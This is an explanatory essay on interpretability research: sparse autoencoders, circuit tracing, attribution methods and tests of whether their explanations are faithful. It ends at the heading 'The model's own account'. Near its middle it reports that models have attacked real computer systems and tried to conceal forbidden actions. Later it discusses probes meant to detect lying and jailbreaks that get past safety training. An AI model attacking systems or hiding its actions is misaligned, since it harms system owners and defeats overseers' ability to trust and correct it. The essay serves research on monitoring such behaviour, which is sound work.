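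Bressan and colleagues call a target in the third group "interpretable", but their requirement is weaker than the usual meaning of the word. If the tests can be weighted sums, every relu network with a yes-or-no answer belongs to this group, since the exact conversion gives a tree whose depth is at most the number of hidden units plus one. That depth is constant, but it may be 10,000. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find a tree, and different distributions may need different trees.

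Finding the tree may be easier with access to the network's internal activity. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a method that takes polynomial time if that activity already represents the paths of a suitable tree. Trepan and VIPER can't take advantage of this because they use only the network's outputs. Finding out whether a particular network has such a structure requires examining its parts.

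Converting a tree into a network is much easier. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system in which a user writes a small tree and a program converts it exactly into a network with the same structure. One layer computes the tests and the next combines them into branches. A sigmoid replaces each yes-or-no test so that training can adjust the test. The system still relies on approximation to convert an existing network into a tree. The user's tree is readable from the start because a person chose its tests, as Shapiro's experts did for the chess ending.

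## Taking a neural network apart into parts with meanings

Researchers can also study a network's own parts instead of training a tree to imitate its answers. They look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that stand for some property of the input, and then work out how these features combine to produce an answer. This work is usually called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to attempts in the 1980s to find out what hidden units had learned.

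Researchers can start by examining a single unit, and sometimes this is enough to find its meaning. In 2014, two researchers found that early layers of an image network detected edges and that later layers responded to more complex patterns. Others found units in language networks that tracked open quotation marks or the length of a line. But many units respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

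### Why one unit may respond to unrelated things

The usual explanation is superposition, the crowding of features into too few units that Gorton and Lewis blamed for adversarial examples. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with five concepts packed into two units. Suppose each concept has its own pattern of activity, and the five patterns point in evenly spaced directions around a circle:

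| Concept | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Lamp | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit A is positive for dogs, apples and lamps, so someone who studied it alone would find a confusing mixture. A later layer can still tell the concepts apart. To detect a dog, it multiplies the two values by the numbers in the dog row and adds the results. If the input contains only a dog, this gives 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and lamp, and −0.81 for heart and boat, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the dog.

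The arrangement can fail when two concepts occur together. A dog and a heart produce the activity (0.19, 0.59), which scores 0.62 for apple and 0.19 each for dog and heart, so the later layer detects an apple that isn't there. But if each concept is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about one input in a thousand. The network can therefore represent three extra concepts while making few mistakes. With thousands of units, there are vastly more directions that hardly interfere with each other.

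Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Units that respond to several concepts don't prove it, because such units can also arise in networks with enough units to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features share units, a researcher has to separate them again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this from examples of the first network's activity. Let x be the list of activity values in one layer. The autoencoder computes a much longer list f of feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

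f = relu(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df

Each column of D is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

while keeping every column of D at length 1. The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activity differs from the original. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to 0 on any given input. (Many versions also add a constant when they rebuild x, or limit the number of active features directly.)

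Suppose the autoencoder has learned the patterns of the five concepts. It computes each concept's feature by multiplying the score described above by 1.5, subtracting 0.5, and applying the relu. An apple at strength 0.8 produces the activity (0.25, 0.76), which means little to a reader. The apple feature is 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.7. For dog and heart, 1.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 is negative, so the relu sets both features to 0. The other two features are also 0. The rebuilt activity is 0.7 times the apple pattern, or (0.22, 0.67). Its squared error is 0.01, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07, for a total of 0.08.

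The same activity also equals exactly 1.29 times the dog pattern plus 1.29 times the heart pattern. This combination has no error, but its penalty is 0.26, so the objective favours the apple pattern alone. The penalty builds in the assumption that few of the network's features are active at once. If that assumption is wrong for some kind of information, the autoencoder will still produce a list of features, and the objective does not test whether they are the network's own.

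By mid-2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from networks with billions of weights. Many of these features have a clearer meaning than single units do. Barez and colleagues list persistent problems, including features that never become active, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder can learn, and a higher number may split one feature into several narrower ones.

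### From features to circuits

Features don't come with names after training. To label one, a researcher collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. The label can be misleading if the researcher looks only at the strongest inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

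Researchers can test a feature's label by setting the feature to zero, or raising it, while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as the label implies. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a pattern counts as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and affects behaviour connected with that concept. More than one pattern may meet this definition for the same concept. For example, if raising one feature makes a language model refuse requests, the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

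A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together carry out one computation. The parts may be features, single units or whole layers. To test a circuit, researchers first disable everything outside it to see whether it can perform the computation alone. They then disable the circuit to see whether the rest of the network can perform the computation without it.

Most of this research is on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every word or symbol in its input. Attention layers copy information from one position to another, while ordinary layers of units, like the hidden layer in the umbrella network, work on each position separately. Each layer adds its results to these lists, so researchers can ask how much each part contributed.

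### A network that adds on a circle

The most complete success is with a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with counting starting again at 0 after 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which equals 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, the network answered nearly all the others correctly.

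Nobody had told the network how to add, and its method isn't one that people would normally use. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For a number a, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It then computes the cosine of the sum, with a matching formula for the sine:

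cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the last step computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single value of k isn't reliable, because some wrong answers come very close to 1. The network therefore uses five values and adds up the results. For 55 + 71, if all five count equally, the correct answer 13 and the wrong answer 21 score as follows:

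| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues noticed the method when they broke the network's weights down into waves of different frequencies and found that only five frequencies mattered. They then checked it at each stage. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

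The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. They reduce roughly 227,000 weights to a description that someone who remembers school trigonometry can follow. This also answers Burrell in one respect, because it shows that people can sometimes learn a network's rule even when it looks nothing like human reasoning.

However, the task is unusually well suited to this kind of analysis, since it has an exact mathematical structure and the network does nothing else. The analysis took a great deal of manual work, and it does not necessarily apply to other networks that can do the same sums. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods that transformers learn for this task, the "Clock" and a less familiar one called the "Pizza".

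### Transformers with mostly zero weights

A network might be easier to take apart if training discouraged it from mixing its computations together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. Each unit therefore had few connections, which made it hard to spread a concept over many units.

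The researchers tested the networks on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing all other parts of the network at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

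The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. At the opening mark, one unit detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. Where the quoted text is about to end, an attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The network then predicts the same kind of mark. A person can check each connection in this account.

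Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. People who understand this can predict that the network will fail on long nested lists, because extra symbols lower the average. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among fifty symbols they give only 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues found that the network did fail on such lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying this unusual network revealed something about ordinary ones.

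These are the clearest circuits so far in networks trained on real text, but they cover very little of what the networks do. The researchers chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a working day interpreting each by hand. Even the main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses nine of them. The components for counting brackets have 283 connections, and some parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

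Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network can improve both, although the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They expect sparse networks will never match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They hope to use sparse networks as models for study, or to link a sparse network to an ordinary one. In an early test of such a link, changing the sparse network's record of the quotation mark changed which mark the ordinary network predicted.

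### One prompt in a commercial language model

The AI company Anthropic has tried to trace computations in a full-sized commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It published the results in 2025 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and explained the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Both appeared in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate what the model's layers of units compute. They then replace those layers with the transcoder's features in a copy of the model. For one prompt, they graph the active features and calculate how much each contributed to the next. If a feature has strength 2 and its connection to another has weight 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature.

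For one prompt, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", which could come from a two-step inference or a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Other features, which respond to the word "capital", activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the Texas features together activate features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also has a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the inference and the memorised association.

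The researchers tested the graph by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and adding California features from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

The researchers say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published examples are successes. In tests on a smaller model, the copy predicted the same next word as the original only about half of the time, so each graph includes correction terms for what the features miss. The method also takes as given which words the attention layers draw information from, so it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why.

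### What fits within a person's time and memory

The simplified graph for Dallas has about half a dozen groups of features, which a reader can follow one link at a time, like a path through a tree. The researchers kept it small by merging many related features, and they gave each group a familiar name. Readers already know what "Texas" means, as Shapiro's chess players knew what "double attack" meant. Without such grouping, the graphs can be far too large to follow. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier method, based on sparse autoencoders, whose circuits had thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections.

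Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A lawyer or doctor with one important question might accept that, but nobody could do it for every answer a model gives in a day. Each explanation also covers only one prompt, so a reader of the Dallas graph has learned little about what the model will do with a different question, like someone who has followed a single path in a large decision tree.

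The dictionary of features is also too long for a person to read in full. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Reading one label every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, and would not cover the connections between the features.

### Explanations that AI models write

Researchers therefore increasingly use AI models to write the labels and test them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) applies this to single weights. For each weight, a program finds the places in a text where removing the weight most changes the network's predictions. A language model then proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous symbol is a quotation mark and the current one is a word".

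The test requires each rule to be neither too narrow nor too broad. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the network's prediction error by 0.0010. If the weight is kept only where the rule applies, the error is 0.0001 above normal, so the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If the weight is kept only where the rule does not apply, the error is 0.0008 above normal, so those places recover 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. The rule may apply to at most half of the text, and it must also work on new text.

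In two sparse transformers, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights had a short, reliable rule for when they matter, compared with only 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary transformers. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to explain, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse networks still had no such rule. The rules also don't explain what a weight contributes when it matters.

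Automatic explanations label a network's features, so someone worried about a subject can search for labels that mention it, as an auditor can search a tree for the word "address". But that person then relies on labels that nobody has read. Someone who checks 300 random labels and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all labels are wrong. In a dictionary of 30 million features, that still allows for nearly 300,000 wrong labels, and the labels of dangerous features may be among them.

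I would not call a network understandable to people merely because an AI model has labelled it.

 Labels of this kind are closer to an index, which helps people find the parts worth studying and still leaves the studying to them.

### Whether units were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire questioned whether features need separating at all. He had co-authored the 2020 article that helped make the unit for cats and cars famous by presenting it as a mixture of unrelated things. After looking at the unit again, he concluded that it responds to V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

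Cammarata thinks that most puzzling units start with one meaning and gain related ones during training. One unit in a language model responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the combination arbitrary.

In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, found that roughly 90% do, counting the positive and negative sides of each unit separately. Only 2–4% were left unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

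Whether a part of a network has one meaning depends on what counts as one meaning. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts the fox and the snail. But an ingenious person can find a theme in almost any collection, and looser themes predict less. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes his view that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

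Nanda also objects that knowing each unit's main meaning doesn't give a complete picture, because units may do something quite different in combination. The five concepts in two units show why this matters. Cammarata expects the opposite as the work progresses, because each unit someone understands limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. His evidence so far is about the meanings of single units, and doesn't show that people can combine them into an account of what a large model will do.

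### Arguments about the goal

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared AI development to a bus that people can't stop but can steer, and argued that they need to see inside the models to steer well. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Goodfire's *intentional design* calls the comparison too optimistic, because the driver steers only once every few hours, looking in a fogged-up mirror and using a wheel that isn't properly connected. Goodfire proposes using interpretability during training as well as afterwards.

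In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks are complex systems, which people seldom understand by working up from the smallest parts. A model may take up a terabyte, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out almost all of it. They recommended studying broad patterns of activity, such as one connected with honesty, without first explaining the parts.

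The network for modular addition shows that many weights can sometimes be explained briefly, in this case because one rule covered all the sums. A language model also has to store many separate facts, and the capital of Texas can't be derived from the capital of France. A complete account of such a model would be long in any notation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. This is a strong objection to the hope that a person could understand a whole model, but a weaker one to tracing a single computation, as in the Dallas example.

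The large laboratories have since moved towards narrower goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with practical tests. One attraction is that a test can show whether a method works, whereas it is hard to tell whether a partial description of a network improves anyone's understanding of it. The simplest suitable tool may be a weighted sum of a layer's activity that indicates, for example, that a model is probably lying. Such a sum can be useful even if it doesn't help anyone follow how the model produced the lie.

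Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim used to be a full account of the mechanisms in neural networks, but over the past year it has shifted to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

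Anthropic hasn't abandoned the older tools, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe new kinds of sparse autoencoder. But an investigator who asks why a model attacked a particular computer needs a correct explanation of only one event and can spend days on it, which is a much more realistic task for a person than reading 30 million features.

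## Tests of whether explanations of networks are true

An investigator who asks why a model attacked a computer needs a way to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right. An explanation can be unfaithful or incomplete. Suppose a lender's network rejects anyone who is behind on other debts or earns less than $20,000, and an applicant has both problems. If the lender blames her short credit history, the explanation is unfaithful, because the network doesn't use credit history. If the lender mentions only her debts, the explanation is true but incomplete, and she may pay them off and apply again, only to be rejected because of her income.

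### Scoring the inputs

Many explanations of networks are lists of scores, called attributions, for how much each input mattered. For an image, the scores form the picture of influential pixels that Lipton discussed. The simplest score is the gradient, or slope, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. This score can mislead. If one input has raised a sigmoid's output to 0.999, raising that input further changes almost nothing, so its gradient is near zero even though the output is high only because of it.

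A popular method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, such as a black image, and moving in a straight line to the actual case x. It averages the slope along the way:

score of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average slope for input j between b and x

In a model that outputs x times y, the slope for x is y. As the inputs move from a baseline of (0, 0) to a case of (2, 3), y rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so x scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for y is x, which averages 1, so y scores 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline. SHAP, another widely used method, also produces scores that add up this way, but it usually compares the case with the training data instead of a single baseline.

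### Scrambling the network

Pictures of influential pixels often look convincing because they tend to highlight the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether such pictures depend on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the picture at each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what, for example, a 7 looks like, so its pictures should differ from those of a properly trained one.

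Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using one of the network's later layers. But the pictures from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without access to the network.

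Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several layers, but the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counts for or against an answer, were scrambled almost at once. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a bright object on a dark background shows up whatever the slopes are. Someone who looked only at the outline could easily mistake the picture from a random network for a real explanation.

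A method that ignores the weights can't show what a network has learned. Passing the tests proves much less than failing them, because a picture can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. But failing may not be conclusive either. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results of the weight test depend on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, there is little to highlight besides the bird, whether the network is trained or random. The paper's tests used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. In these tests, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the answer, and both it and plain gradients passed.

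### Different behaviour, same score

People often want to know what would happen if an input changed. An applicant with a positive score for income might conclude that earning more would help her. To see why this doesn't follow, consider two networks with one input x, a baseline of 0, and a case at x = 1:

- Network A's output is x.
- Network B's output is 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x after that.

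Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the case. Since scores must add up to the difference between these outputs, the input's score is 1 in both networks. But raising x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. For any score and any behaviour near a case, some network has both, so the score alone can't reveal the behaviour. In the worst case, someone who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours is no more likely to detect a real effect than to report one that doesn't exist, so they are not guaranteed to do better than by tossing a coin.

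The theorem covers methods whose scores add up and which, if the model only adds separate effects, score each input as if it were alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also requires that the inputs vary continuously and that the baseline lie at least partly outside the region the question is about. Finally, the kind of model must be flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, like B. ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most methods give correct answers for linear models.

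Trained networks might be easier to explain than the theorem suggests, since nobody picks them to fool the user. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They used explanation methods to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on either question. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

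To find the right answers, the researchers had moved one input up and down in twenty small steps and run the network each time. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users do much the same in practice, once they have decided exactly what they want to know. Burrell did something similar when she deleted words from an email and reran the spam filter. The scores from Integrated Gradients correctly divide up the difference between the network's output for the case and its output for the baseline, but they become unfaithful when someone reads them as predictions of what happens when an input changes.

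Rankings of inputs have another problem when inputs are correlated. Suppose income and rent vary together, and retraining produces equally accurate networks, some of which rely more on income and others on rent, just as thousands of different trees can fit the same data. A ranking that stays the same after retraining and always places one of the two above the other will be wrong for some of these networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove a general version of this result for correlated inputs, that no ranking can be faithful (correct for each network), stable (unchanged by retraining) and complete (without ties) at once. A bank could instead report income and rent as tied, which is less informative but won't mislead an applicant.

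### Features that depend on the starting point

Internal features seem to explain a network more directly, because they describe what happens inside it. Some researchers have hoped that sparse autoencoders would eventually list all of a model's features, so that someone could check the list and confirm, for example, that the model will never lie. That hope assumes there is one correct list.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the assumption by training two autoencoders on the same layer of the same network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its pattern for detecting activity and its pattern for rebuilding that activity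 each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the matching pattern in its partner. A similarity of 1 means the patterns have the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

The two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features in a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 features in the larger Llama 3 8B. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder still appeared in none of the others.

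Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other autoencoder had no similar feature. The best interpretation is that each dictionary is incomplete, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as one useful way of dividing up the activity. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. Overlap also depends on the method. Overlap was higher for autoencoders with the older penalty on total feature strength, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders found that over 90% of features were shared.

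### Good labels for a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a test similar to the one for pictures of influential pixels. They trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random. A language model then wrote a label for each feature and used the label to judge which highlighted words had really activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with larger models, labels for random networks scored about as well as labels for trained ones. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control, where the researchers took a trained model and replaced each word's numerical code with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

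A random network still handles the same word in much the same way each time, so one of its features can respond to "Tuesday" and be correctly labeled as doing so. The label is true, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the scores didn't reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, whereas in random ones most features responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite an experiment on chess games in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

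In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activity in 100 units from 3,200 known features, so that they had a correct answer to check against. About 20 features were active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four leading kinds of autoencoder rebuilt the activity fairly well, capturing 71% of its variation. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Missing rare features is a problem for auditors, who would be looking for things like rare but dangerous behaviour.

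They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. On a scale up to 1, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels described their features, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For precise editing of the model's knowledge, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary autoencoders, because the most successful version could still learn a lot. Its feature patterns had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a pattern can do that and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Even so, the result shows that high scores on the usual tests don't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

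### Two circuits for one answer

A circuit is meant to explain more about a network than a list of features does. The following small network shows why a circuit that gives the right answers on its own may still be a false explanation. The network should output "yes" if exactly one of two facts, a and b, is true. Each fact is represented as 1 if true and 0 if false.

u₁ = relu(a + b)
u₂ = relu(a + b − 1)
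u₃ = relu(a − b)
u₄ = relu(b − a)
output = ½(u₁ − 2u₂) + ½(u₃ + u₄)

The network answers "yes" if its output is above 0.25. With u₃ and u₄ switched off, it still gives the right answer in all four cases. Someone who found this circuit would say that the network counts the true facts and cancels its answer when the count reaches two. With u₁ and u₂ switched off instead, the network is also right in all four cases. The explanation would then be that it measures the difference between the facts. The two circuits share no units, and their explanations describe different methods.

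Each explanation correctly describes half of the network. It is false only if someone presents it as how the whole network gets its answer. Switching off one circuit at a time would reveal the problem, because the network would keep working each time. But in a large model, researchers may not know there is a second circuit to look for.

The circuit that researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which aims to guarantee that circuits are stable, reviews evidence that different examples of the same concept, or paraphrases of the same prompts, can lead to substantially different circuits. Some circuits match the network on the examples used to find them but fail on others. Explanations can take forms other than circuits, too. Barez and colleagues recall work from the 1990s that described a network that reads a sentence one symbol at a time as a machine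 that moves between a limited number of states.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

People normally want the smallest circuit that works, but a network of 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ possible subsets of units. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search are NP-hard, including finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the answer for just one input. The difficulty remains even in shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee even a result close to the best one for many of these problems.

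Part of the trouble is that adding a unit to a working circuit can break it, whereas adding a variable to a sufficient set of input variables never does. In the network above, adding u₁ to the circuit of u₃ and u₄ wrongly raises the output for two true facts from 0 to 1. A program that tries removing each unit once can therefore stop with more units than necessary. Suppose it starts with all four units and removes u₂ first. This causes an error, so the program puts u₂ back. It then removes u₁ without error, but it can't remove u₃ or u₄. It stops with three units, although it could now remove u₂ as well. A second pass would fix this example, but repeated passes don't always find the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated searches with provable guarantees.

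Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier goals. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit known to be essential, even if other units are superfluous. If more and more units are switched off in a fixed order, at some point removing one more must break the network, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. A computer can find such a point among 1,000 units in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit is useful to someone who wants to disable a behaviour, but it may be far too large for a person to read.

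These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to analyse. They do mean that a program's failure to find a smaller circuit is weak evidence that none exists.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers have also asked whether explanations help with tasks with measurable results. If features capture what a model represents, they should at least be useful for detecting things in the model's activity.

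The usual way to detect something in a network is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activity trained on labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that use autoencoder features with several ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They expected the features to help when examples were few, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong. For each task with reliable labels, they picked the method that did best on a validation set, first without the autoencoder probes and then with them. Adding the autoencoder probes did not improve average performance under any of these conditions. With plenty of good data, they picked autoencoder probes for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoder probes also generalised worse when the test examples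 differed in language or style from the training examples.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first, which nearly misled the team. Their advantage vanished when the team worked harder on the simple alternative.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safety training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

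One of their experiments helps to explain why. They trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, and it also did worse on new jailbreaks. The autoencoder had therefore lost information that mattered for the task. This is direct evidence of incompleteness, but it doesn't imply that the features' labels were wrong. The team gave research on autoencoders lower priority but kept them as a tool.

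Autoencoders have also done badly at steering, which means changing a model's activity to change what it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make models include particular concepts in their answers. Another model rated the answers on their use of the concept, relevance and fluency. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Autoencoders weren't competitive at steering or at detecting the concepts.

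Better labels seem to fix part of this problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, instead of using labels from a language model. They also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each feature. Steering then worked nearly as well as a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from inaccurate labels on usable features. But the method kept only the 50 best matches from each set of posts, so the results are weak evidence about a feature picked at random from the dictionary.

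Comparisons like these measure usefulness rather than truth. An explanation could be correct and still perform worse than a method trained directly for the task. A probe that detects harmful requests perfectly may give a person no understanding of how the model handles them.

### The model's own account

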